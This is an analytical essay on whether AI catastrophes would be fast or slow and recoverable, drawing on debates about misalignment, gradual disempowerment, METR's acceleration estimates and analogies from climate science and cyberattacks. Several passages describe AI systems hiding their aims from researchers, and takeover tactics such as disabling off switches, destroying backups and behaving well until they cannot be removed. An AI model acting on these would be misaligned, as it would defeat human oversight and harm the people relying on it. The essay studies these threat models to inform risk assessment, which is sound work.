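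The same reasoning applies to an AI company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would bring benefits worth 10 in the first year. In the second year, there is an 80% chance that the model proves harmless and brings another 30, and a 20% chance that it causes a lasting loss of 70. By waiting a year, the company would find out whether the model is harmless.

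| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 70) = 20 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Wait a year, then release only if harmless | 0.8 × 30 = 24 |

Waiting is better than releasing the model now by 4, although the company would release it now if it compared only the first two choices. Without new information, a release in the second year would be worth 24 − 14 = 10. With the information, the company can avoid the bad outcome, which raises the expected value to 24. The information is therefore worth 14, but by waiting the company gives up the 10 it would have gained in the first year.

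Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls the 14 option value and writes it in general form as

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the second-year results of releasing and not releasing, and E means the expected value. The first term is what the company expects if it learns the truth before choosing, and the second is what it expects if it has to choose without knowing. The difference can't be negative, because the company could always ignore what it learned. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for the net gain from waiting, which is 4 here.

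Now suppose the company could recall every copy at the end of the first year if the model proved dangerous. Releasing it immediately would be worth 10 + 24 = 34, so there would be no reason to wait. The uncertainty is the same as before, and only the ability to undo the decision has changed. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* likewise concludes that uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of a business investment that can be reversed. The calculation is also the same whether the loss of 70 happens in one night or builds up over the second year.

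Waiting isn't always best, even before an irreversible choice. Fisher points out that nothing is gained by postponing a decision if no information will arrive. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, the company may lose its first-year benefits by waiting without protecting anybody. If those benefits were worth 15, releasing now would be worth 25 and narrowly beat waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a decision-maker should commit only when the loss from delay exceeds the expected value of waiting for information. Option value may also be small in practice. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about how to value the forest.

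Prevention can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that in climate policy, spending on emissions cuts and the damage from warming may both be irreversible. A pause on AI development would be easier to reverse if it expired unless a legislature renewed it, which would partly address Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about the growth of state power.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero, much as better measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction between speculative and other risks, and notes that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research can settle the question, the option value of waiting is higher. They could answer that people learn most about a technology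 by using it. That is a good argument for releases that a company can withdraw, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights first.

### Do smaller failures teach enough?

Barak's main objection is to premise 4. He expects AI systems to gain abilities and responsibilities step by step, as if Bob were promoted from intern to manager and later elected mayor. He thinks that if their goals were going wrong, people would see increasingly large failures long before one killed everybody. Researchers could use what they learned from each generation to align the next. He accepts that they might ignore the warnings, but then humanity would have had many chances and missed them all. Barak also writes that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which it is too late. That is weak evidence, though, because even if such a threshold existed, nobody would have crossed it yet.

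The strongest reply is that AI systems may learn to hide their failures. In the discussion of Barak's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a case in which systems above a certain level of ability can reliably conceal their aims, but can't take over until they are much more capable. Researchers could catch and study only systems below that level, but their methods would have to work on those above it. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about such scheming added that safety training may reduce visible misbehaviour to almost nothing, and so look like progress, without removing its cause.

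Greenblatt also worried that rapid progress would leave too little time for this research. So speed does matter to premise 4, because a slower rise in capability gives people more chances to find methods that work.

The researcher Sam Marks offered a useful way to combine these points in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. At each level of AI capability there is some chance of a catastrophe from which nobody can recover, and work on weaker systems can lower it. If p₁ is the chance at the first level, p₂ at the second and so on, the chance of getting through n levels is

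(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With five levels and a 10% risk at each, humanity would have a 59% chance of getting through them all. If people learned enough at each level to halve the risk at the next, the chance would rise to about 82%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the first two levels, before people had much chance to learn.

Yudkowsky says he never claimed that people can learn nothing from weaker systems, only that they may not learn enough. The disagreement is therefore about how fast the risks fall, which his space probe example can't settle. Barak's expectation that failures will be visible can't settle it either, unless researchers can show that they would notice a system trying to hide its failures.

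### What would prevent recovery?

Another objection is to premise 2. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller argues that people are "not so weak as to be unable to recover" from errors made in the normal course of science and technology. People have recovered from such errors so far, but history can't include an error that nobody survived to record.

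Still, advocates of prevention should explain why recovery would be impossible, because the stakes can be so large that calling a danger irreversible could justify almost any precaution, even if the label rested on a guess. Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. On that assumption, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Bostrom limits this reasoning somewhat. He recommends maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, and he rejects the rule of always choosing the action with the best worst case.

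Extinction rules out recovery, but anyone who warns of it still has to explain why an AI would kill everyone and not just a great many people. If a takeover left survivors, the best reason to think they couldn't recover is that the AI would resist. Unlike a flood, a system with its own goals might try to stop people from rebuilding by disabling the off switch, taking over the factories that make replacement parts, and watching for anyone organizing against it. People would have a better chance of regaining control if they had kept equipment it couldn't reach and enough skilled workers to run essential services without AI. Resilience can therefore make premise 2 less likely to be true, unless the system is capable enough to defeat those preparations.

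Barak doubts that takeover would be a single event, because AI systems are likely to acquire the necessary abilities at different times, and several companies will be running their own systems. Perhaps some systems could stop the others. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a plan for AI systems to police one another would also have to work the first time. That is true, and the plan could fail, but they would still have to show that the systems would probably cooperate against people. Barak partly agrees with them. He thinks that once AI runs much of the world's infrastructure, if all the systems turned on people at once, they could do enough damage to cause extinction.

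## The case that slow harms can become final

Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI system that seizes control. Other writers argue that even without such a seizure, people could lose control permanently through years of changes that each looked manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms would be serious but unlikely to be existential. The disagreement is largely about whether people would remain able to correct the process.

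### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or leaves humanity in unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

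She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the story, AI-generated fakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments monitor their citizens, and do so more closely when citizens resist. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a proper universal basic income, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

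People live with all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions lose electricity. Financial markets, which AI has already made unstable, crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Minor faults in AI systems become serious as conditions change, and hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

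Engineers might ordinarily repair the damage from a cyberattack within weeks. In Kasirzadeh's scenario they can't, because slow damage has already used up the trust, money and cooperation that repairs require. Each disruption leaves society a little less able to correct itself, so the next one is more likely to add to the damage. The gradual damage therefore determines whether people can recover, but they find out only when something sudden happens.

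Her two types don't cover all four combinations of speed and recoverability. Both are irreversible by definition, so neither includes a catastrophe, sudden or slow, from which people recover. The accumulative type ends in an abrupt collapse, so it also leaves out losses that stay gradual to the end.

The story is also better at explaining how damage could accumulate than why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh concludes only that recovery would be extremely hard and irreversible collapse a real possibility. She considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence of how fast and how far trouble spreads, but most economies recovered from it within a few years. To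 show that a collapse would be permanent, she would need to argue that it would leave no region with enough working industry and skilled people to rebuild.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over society without a collapse. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human participation to function. As AI takes over human work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.

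A company that needs workers has to offer wages and conditions they will accept. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the company no longer has to bargain with workers, and people also lose their roles in deciding what the company does. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It has less reason to do so if most of its revenue comes from a few AI companies.

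The argument about culture is less obvious. For most of history, ideas could spread only through human minds, so beliefs that stopped people from working or raising children tended to die out with the groups that held them. Once AI systems can produce and pass on culture themselves, ideas that are bad for people no longer face this limit. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this a great point, though he rejects much of the wider argument.

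All of this can happen without a power-seeking AI. For example, a manager may replace an accounts department with software just to keep up with a competitor who did so last year.

People who hear the argument often answer that one system will repair the others. They say that the state will redistribute income if automation destroys wages, that democratic culture will restrain the state if it stops serving people, and that a new law or economic policy will fix culture if it drifts away from human interests. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025) compares this to a shell game, in which the object is always under another cup. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the economy, the state and culture are all becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

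Suppose people who have lost their jobs ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The government used to worry about strikes, but unemployed people have no work to withhold. It does worry that the companies will move abroad if it taxes them. The campaigners then try to win over the public, but most people get their news from AI systems that those companies own.

### Which step makes it irreversible?

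The argument begins with the premises that AI will replace most human work and that institutions that need people less will serve them less. Even if both premises are true, people could lose influence for a generation and then win it back, as many groups have done. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human influence as a number from 0 to 1, and they likewise caution that a low number doesn't show the loss is permanent.

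The process is supposed to become irreversible because people's means of correcting it depend on the same participation that AI is replacing, and weaken in all three systems together. Strikes, boycotts, tax revolts and mass refusal to obey orders work because somebody needs the people taking part. If these stop working everywhere, people can't use one system to repair the others. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss "effectively irreversible".

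This step could fail if courts and elections kept working after human labour had lost its value, because people could then use them to regain control of the economy. Pensioners have a great deal of political influence without working, but this is weak evidence about a country where hardly anybody works, because pensioners live among workers whose taxes the state needs and who expect to retire themselves.

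Other mechanisms could make the loss harder to reverse. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people may lose skills such as critical thinking and decision-making once it no longer makes sense to rely on human judgement. A hospital that wanted to stop using AI for diagnosis might have the legal right to do so but have no doctors who had ever diagnosed a patient without it. It could train new ones, but that would be slow if no one with that experience was left to teach them.

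*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can't rebuild lost human capacity through their normal processes. Past that point, retraining people would cost so much for so long that no institution would rationally choose it over AI systems that already did the work well. This may be a weaker condition than irreversibility, because a government might pay for retraining in an emergency even if it never would in an ordinary budget. The loss would be irreversible only if nobody could realistically be persuaded to pay.

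Sahoo also suggests that procedures for challenging AI decisions could make matters worse. A ministry might set up a register of objections, consider each one, and then use the register as evidence that it can safely delegate more decisions to AI. People could still object, but their objections would not change the outcome. This seems plausible for such a register, but it is a poor argument against a court that can overturn decisions.

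*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, points out that Kulveit and his colleagues' framework depends on today's institutions serving people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If those institutions already correct themselves badly, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and his colleagues assume, and the point of no return may be closer.

### Would people let it happen?

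Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks these accounts make people too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he writes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group rely "exclusively" on positive feedback, which reinforces the harm, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow or reverse it, such as protest, political conflict and regulation.

Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt companies' training data, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than earlier generations.

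Jedlička also argues that people may react before the technology arrives. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to surpass people could similarly transform politics. The reaction might redirect or stop AI development, so predicting disempowerment might prevent it. He calls this a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological singularity people expected.

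"Exclusively" is too strong, because Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and says that negative feedback may fail to contain the process beyond some threshold. Citizens in her account resist surveillance, but resistance never makes anything better, and Jedlička is right that she doesn't explain why it would fail. He says that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution only briefly and assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would contain it. Much of the argument for irreversibility depends on that large assumption.

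The best reply, which follows from Kulveit's own argument, is that people may resist throughout the process but become less able to win. The Hollywood writers' strike put pressure on studios because they needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, studios could ignore writers who were just as angry and well organized.

A simple model, with invented numbers, makes the point more exact. Let H be people's influence on Sienicki and Sienicki's scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that pressure to delegate removes an amount e each year, while people win back

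r × H × (1 − H)

The factor 1 − H means that people try harder as they lose more, which is the kind of resistance Jedlička wants to include. The factor H means that their efforts achieve less as their influence falls. If r = 0.4 and e = 0.064, influence settles at 0.8, where yearly gains and losses are equal. People recover from setbacks as long as H stays above 0.2. Below that, each year they win back less than they lose, and their influence falls towards zero.

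Now suppose that tougher competition raises e to 0.12, starting from an influence of 0.8.

| Years after the increase | Influence (H) | Result of returning e to 0.064 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | People recover |
| 15 | 0.39 | People recover |
| 21 | 0.19 | Influence keeps falling |

People resist in every year, but the same remedy works in year 15 and fails in year 21. The decline also slows before it accelerates. People lose 0.056 in the first year and only about 0.02 in the tenth, so an observer halfway through might think the decline was levelling off.

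A government that cut e to 0.03 in year 21 would still succeed. The loss becomes irreversible only when nobody can realistically make a large enough cut. Real societies may behave quite differently, but the model shows why adding resistance to a scenario doesn't settle whether people can recover. That also depends on whether they lose the ability to resist as their influence falls.

Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or even fix a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, since past societies' success in correcting their mistakes doesn't guarantee that people will correct this one. Even under peaceful coexistence with AI, he says, people could lose control permanently. England's kings fought to keep their power, and one was executed. The monarchy later returned, but it never recovered the authority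 it had claimed. Conflict makes a smooth decline less likely, but either side could win.

His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. He expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss. If even one large country kept its people skilled and its institutions responsive, it might help others recover, or at least show them that another arrangement was possible. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument need to show that competition would force that country to follow the rest or leave it too weak to matter. That may well happen if AI brings a large military advantage, but the claim needs a separate argument.

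### Time to notice and power to act

While Jedlička expects people to fight back, Davidson expects them to understand the problem in time to solve it. He writes that by the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond. But gradual disempowerment would give people time to study it as it unfolded and to respond with powerful AI's help, so he suggests leaving most of the work on it until then.

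Davidson's case for recoverability rests on more than slowness, because he also explains who would act. He argues that people will still own companies and other assets when wages disappear, so income will continue to flow to them. A few dozen people will control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful, these leaders will learn that they are about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

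This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it is less comforting for people outside the small group. Their income would depend on owning assets, and their ownership would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The leaders might be able to restore everyone else's influence but would have little reason to, so most people's loss could be permanent, whether we call it disempowerment or concentration of power.

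Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is more pessimistic about the leaders too. He expects people to keep handing power to AI voluntarily even if developers align it with its users, and doubts that humans would survive the result for long. Kulveit questions how much AI advisers would help, because a powerful company or government will probably have built them after weaker AI has already changed that institution's goals. The adviser may serve the institution very well without faithfully representing the person asking for advice.

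Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the argument he criticizes, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his version, people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. Rigorous studies show what is happening while people could still act, but most people ignore the studies and too few want to act. More careful people delegate less, start fewer AI companies and control a shrinking share of the economy.

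A slow process is less likely to take people by surprise, but they may never have a good moment to act. They have little evidence early on, when they still have the power to intervene, and they may have lost that power by the time the evidence is overwhelming.

Better monitoring could produce the evidence sooner. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI development to guard against decisive risks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests studying armed forces over long periods to detect disempowerment before its worst effects. But it warns that humans may lose control so subtly that nobody notices until commanders have ceded their authority. Researchers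 still need to find the thresholds that monitors would watch for, and a way to distinguish AI that helps people do their jobs from AI that displaces their influence.

Governments can test directly whether people could still take decisions back, without waiting for researchers to find these thresholds. A ministry that uses AI to decide benefit claims could have its staff run the service without AI for a week every year. If they couldn't, the ministry would learn that it had lost that ability, perhaps while it could still retrain them. It could also count how often appeals changed decisions, which would show whether objections had any effect. Neither test would show how close a country was to the point of no return, and passing both might only mean that the danger lay elsewhere.

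These exercises would be most valuable where a slow loss could make a sudden one easier. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment raises the risk of a coup. A general planning a coup today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI had replaced most of those soldiers and officials over the previous twenty years, the general could seize power in a night, with far fewer people able to stop it.

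## When speed removes the chance to recover

A coup that takes one night may succeed because nobody has time to organize against it. If the plotters had needed a year, judges, journalists and loyal officers might have stopped them. Speed can therefore make a loss permanent, which is the most serious objection to treating speed and recoverability as separate questions.

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, compares the problem to that of a driver who has perfect brakes but no time to press the pedal. People likewise need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, and AI might make events move too fast for any of this. But AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that AI will probably speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. An event's speed therefore matters only relative to the speed of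 the response, as with the circuit breakers that markets adopted after the Flash Crash.

### The deadline for correction

The condition given earlier for slow adoption, N + R < P, applies to a process of any length. N is the time from the start of the process to detection, R is the response time, and P is the time from the start to the point of no return. If there is no point of no return, people can correct the process however late they are, although the delay may do great harm.

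Three illustrations, with invented numbers, come out differently.

| Illustration | N | R | N + R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack shuts down a country's ports | 1 hour | 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | None |
| A program copies itself across the internet | 5 days | 4 days | 9 days | 8.5 days |
| A tax office comes to depend on AI | 12 years | 8 years | 20 years | 15 years |

The attack on the ports does all its damage in six hours, so the response comes far too late to prevent it. But the harm is limited, because the attackers have nothing left to destroy once the terminals are down, and the operators still have offline backups. Recovery would be no harder if the attack took six minutes, but it would be much harder if the attack also wiped every backup, even if that took a month.

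In the case of the self-copying program, speed decides the outcome. Suppose the number of copies doubles every twelve hours. Engineers notice the program when there are 1,024 copies, and can no longer remove it once there are 131,072, because new copies then appear faster than anyone can delete the old ones. If d is the doubling time, n the number of copies at detection and m the number at the point of no return, the time available is

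d × log₂(m / n)

That is seven doublings, which take three and a half days, but the engineers need four. If the program had doubled once a day, they would have had a week and finished with three days to spare. Noticing the faster program at 256 copies would also have given them enough time, with four and a half days to act. Instead, they permanently lose control of the program, though whether that is a catastrophe depends on what the copies do.

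The tax office's managers notice in year 12 that hardly anyone can do the work without AI. They need eight years to train new staff, but the last people able to teach them retire in year 15, so the office misses its deadline by five years. Suppose most of the harm arrives only in year 30, when the company that runs the AI starts to dictate terms. The managers' plan would still fail, even though it was due to be complete ten years before the harm.

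The climate scientists Lenton, Rockström and colleagues use a similar condition in *Climate tipping points* (2019). They divide the reaction time after an alert, τ, by the time left to avoid a bad outcome, T, and write that we have lost control if τ/T is greater than 1. When the bad outcome is a point of no return, T equals P − N, so this is the same as N + R > P. They thought the time left to prevent some tipping points might already be close to zero, while cutting net emissions to zero would take at least thirty years.

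They multiply this ratio by the probability and the damage to measure how serious an emergency is. The ratio alone is a poor guide to whether the damage will be permanent, because people may recover from the bad outcome. When the port operators notice the attack, they need three weeks to prevent the full damage but have five hours, so the ratio is about 100. The tax office needs eight years and has three, so its ratio is below 3. A government that ranked dangers by this ratio alone would deal with the ports first, and might miss its only chance to save the tax office.

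Response time can vary. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can act on a warning signal before people understand what has gone wrong. But people may hesitate to switch off a system that banks or hospitals rely on, which can slow the response even if the off switch works.

Human checks take time too. In the model of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a review step adds to the delay before controllers can react. Review and rollback help with reversible harm. Only prevention works on irreversible harm, and it requires making the dangerous action unavailable to the agent before the agent starts work. This is almost true by definition, but it is a useful warning to anyone who hopes faster rollback will protect against irreversible harm.

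### When speed alone does the damage

In the example of the self-copying program, a slower process gave people more time to act. Speed can also cause a permanent loss in a system that nobody is trying to manage. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping. *Hopf bifurcations in fast/slow systems with rate-dependent tipping* (2016) explains that a system may have a stable state that moves as conditions change. The system follows that state if conditions change slowly, but above a critical rate of change it falls behind and tips, even though the stable state never disappeared.

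Suppose a species of tree can live only in a strip of land 60 kilometres wide, and its seeds spread one kilometre a year. A warming climate moves the strip 100 kilometres north. If the strip moves half a kilometre a year, the forest keeps up. If it moves three kilometres a year, its southern edge overtakes the northernmost trees after thirty years and the species dies out, even though the final climate is the same.

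This objection is correct for such systems. Institutions that could adapt to a certain amount of AI over forty years might fail to adapt to the same amount over four years.

But some systems can't tip this way however fast conditions change. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) identifies a class of them among systems with a single variable. Roughly, these systems would settle into the new stable state starting from any of the old ones. If the strip moved only 50 kilometres, some trees would already be inside its final position, and the species would survive even if it moved overnight.

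Backups serve the same purpose in the attack on the ports, because they give the operators something to rebuild from however fast the attackers work. A real society has far more than one variable, but the comparison suggests a test for any sudden danger. If all the damage arrived at once, would enough remain for people to recover? If so, speed alone can't make the loss irreversible.

### Events that happen only once

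A single-shot event happens once, or under conditions that never recur, so people can't use trial and error to lower N and R. They may still be able to recover from the event.

In 1967, Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government could prepare drivers and road signs, but it couldn't try the change on a tenth of the traffic first. If the change had gone badly, Sweden could have switched back, but it couldn't have undone any deaths from accidents. By contrast, American hunters killed passenger pigeons for decades and had many chances to see that the flocks were shrinking. The last known bird died in a zoo in 1914.

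Rapid progress can make a danger more like a single-shot event, even if there are warnings. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries about scenarios in which highly capable AI agents arrive soon after the first serious warning. Researchers and governments would then have less time to act on what they had learned. That is a good reason to expect a worse response, but to judge whether people could recover, we would still need to know what the agents could destroy and what people would have left.

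### Sea ice and ice sheets

*Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Sixth Assessment Report, assesses abruptness and irreversibility in separate columns of one table. The chapter calls a large-scale change abrupt if it takes place over a few decades or less, lasts at least a few decades and has substantial effects. A changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural processes would take substantially longer than that to restore the old one. The table covers four kinds of ice, which together show every combination of abrupt or gradual and reversible or irreversible change, each assessed with high confidence.

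| | Reversible within years to decades | Irreversible for decades to millennia |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt change possible** | Arctic winter sea ice | West Antarctic ice sheet |
| **No abrupt change expected** | Arctic summer sea ice | Greenland ice sheet |

If warming continues, the Arctic will probably lose all its summer sea ice this century. But the area of this ice closely follows the global temperature, so it would begin to grow back if the temperature fell. The Greenland ice sheet shrinks much more slowly, yet the IPCC expects the loss to last for millennia even if people reversed the warming. Lenton and colleagues explain that melting lowers the surface of the ice sheet, exposing it to warmer air and causing more melting. A complete loss of summer sea ice is therefore easier to reverse than a partial loss of the ice sheet.

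Greenland's ice sheet may also pass its point of no return long before most of the damage occurs. Lenton and colleagues cite models in which 1.5°C of warming, which could come as early as 2030, is enough to doom the ice sheet. At that temperature it might take ten thousand years to melt, but above 2°C it could take less than a thousand. Speed therefore still matters after the loss has become irreversible. Slower melting could give people many more centuries to move coastal cities, so resilience can be worth paying for even when prevention has permanently failed.

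Crossing a threshold doesn't always mean passing the point of no return. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) say that beyond a tipping point, change usually continues even if its original cause stops. But *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) examines when two linked systems, such as the Atlantic Ocean's circulation and the Amazon rainforest, can temporarily exceed a threshold and still return. Whether they can return depends partly on how quickly each system reacts compared with the other, so speed can affect recoverability even though the two are different properties.

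The climate comparison can't show how recoverable any AI risk is, and its labels need care. The IPCC says that the Atlantic circulation could change abruptly and would be reversible within centuries, so people alive at the time may not live to see it recover. The IPCC's table also considers what would happen if people reversed the warming. An ice sheet may respond too slowly to be saved this way, but it can't act to stop people from trying, as an AI system might.

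### Takeover as a shared cause

Speed and irreversibility are hardest to separate in an AI takeover, because the same abilities could produce both. An AI system far better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion might act before any government could respond, then use those abilities to stop people from undoing the damage.

The timing condition treats N, R and P as fixed, but an adversarial system could change all three. It might hide its preparations, which would increase N. It might cut communications so that engineers needed months for work that usually takes days, which would increase R. It might also destroy spare equipment, which would bring the point of no return closer. If it knew where the backups were, it might destroy even those that would survive an ordinary attack.

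A very fast takeover attempt would therefore give us reason to fear that the loss was permanent, mostly because the speed would be evidence of the system's abilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the system has an overwhelming advantage over people. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the attempt is fast and a 70% chance that the loss is final. If it doesn't, those chances are 30% and 5%. Suppose also that once we know whether the system has the advantage, the speed of the attempt doesn't change the chance that the loss is final.

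Before we know anything about the attempt, the chance of a final loss is

(0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 18%

If we learn that the attempt was fast, the chance of an overwhelming advantage rises from 20% to 40%, and the chance of a final loss becomes

(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.05) = 31%

If we then learn that the system has no such advantage, the figure falls to 5%, even though the attempt was just as fast. For a slow attempt by a system with the advantage, the figure would be 70%. Speed is useful evidence here only because we haven't measured the advantage directly.

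In reality, speed itself would probably matter too. A slow takeover would give people time to disconnect equipment and organize, so the 70% might be too high for a slow attempt. But a very capable system might have good reason to go slowly and behave well until nobody could remove it. Governments that watched only for sudden moves would miss most of a gradual takeover.

A takeover attempt could also be fast and still fail. A system might seize several data centres in an afternoon but depend on people for electricity and replacement chips. If it was running nowhere else, the power companies could cut it off. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping one copy of a system ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on that copy or people can stop them too. Whether the loss would be final depends on what the system could still do after people discovered it.

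### What faster AI progress changes

People may have less time to prepare than they expected. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On one index of benchmark scores, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

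METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster.

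If the pace doubles, the time available for a response may halve. Suppose AI able to cause a particular disaster was four years away at the old pace, and a government needed three years to put defences in place. It would have finished a year early. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the government has about four weeks to spare. At twice the old pace it finishes a year late, and at three times, a year and eight months late. In this example, the government therefore finishes in time at some speeds in METR's range but not at others.

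Defenders can use AI too. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI. Similar help could greatly shorten the time engineers need to find and fix software flaws. It would probably do less for a government that had to pass a law, hire inspectors and replace old hospital equipment.

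METR's estimate covers how fast developers improve AI, but not how fast a particular harm would strike or whether people could recover from it. If the disaster in the example is a wave of attacks on hospital computers, a government that is a year late faces a year of avoidable deaths and expensive repairs, and can then finish its defences. If the disaster is a successful takeover, the government may never finish them, even though the acceleration is the same.

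In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. These views are compatible because crossing a threshold for the pace of research doesn't mean that current models are likely to cause a catastrophe.

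Reactions to the estimate didn't always distinguish the pace of AI development from the harm it might cause. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. That is reasonable, but the claim doesn't specify what those risks are. Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that if AI starts improving itself as soon as the trend suggests, it will probably go badly and is likely to kill everyone, though he allows that it might go well. The acceleration makes his timetable more plausible, but the claim that everyone would die needs separate evidence about what such systems would do and whether anyone could stop them.

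## What past shocks and slow declines show about recovery

Nobody has had to recover from an AI catastrophe yet, so the evidence about recovery comes from other disasters. Some did most of their damage in minutes, while others built up over decades. For each, we can ask how long the harm took, how long repair took, what people used to rebuild, and what they never got back.

### One surviving copy

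In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that spread from computer to computer on its own and soon reached companies around the world. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom, but the attackers had no way to unlock the files, even for victims who paid. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) describes what happened to Maersk, a Danish company that operated nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity.

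NotPetya crippled Maersk's network in an afternoon. Engineers found backups of almost all its individual servers, made three to seven days earlier. But they couldn't find a backup of the domain controllers, the servers that map a network and determine who may use which system. Maersk had about 150 of these, set up to copy their data to one another so that any of them could replace any other. That works well if one server fails, or even twenty, but the attack wiped almost all of them together.

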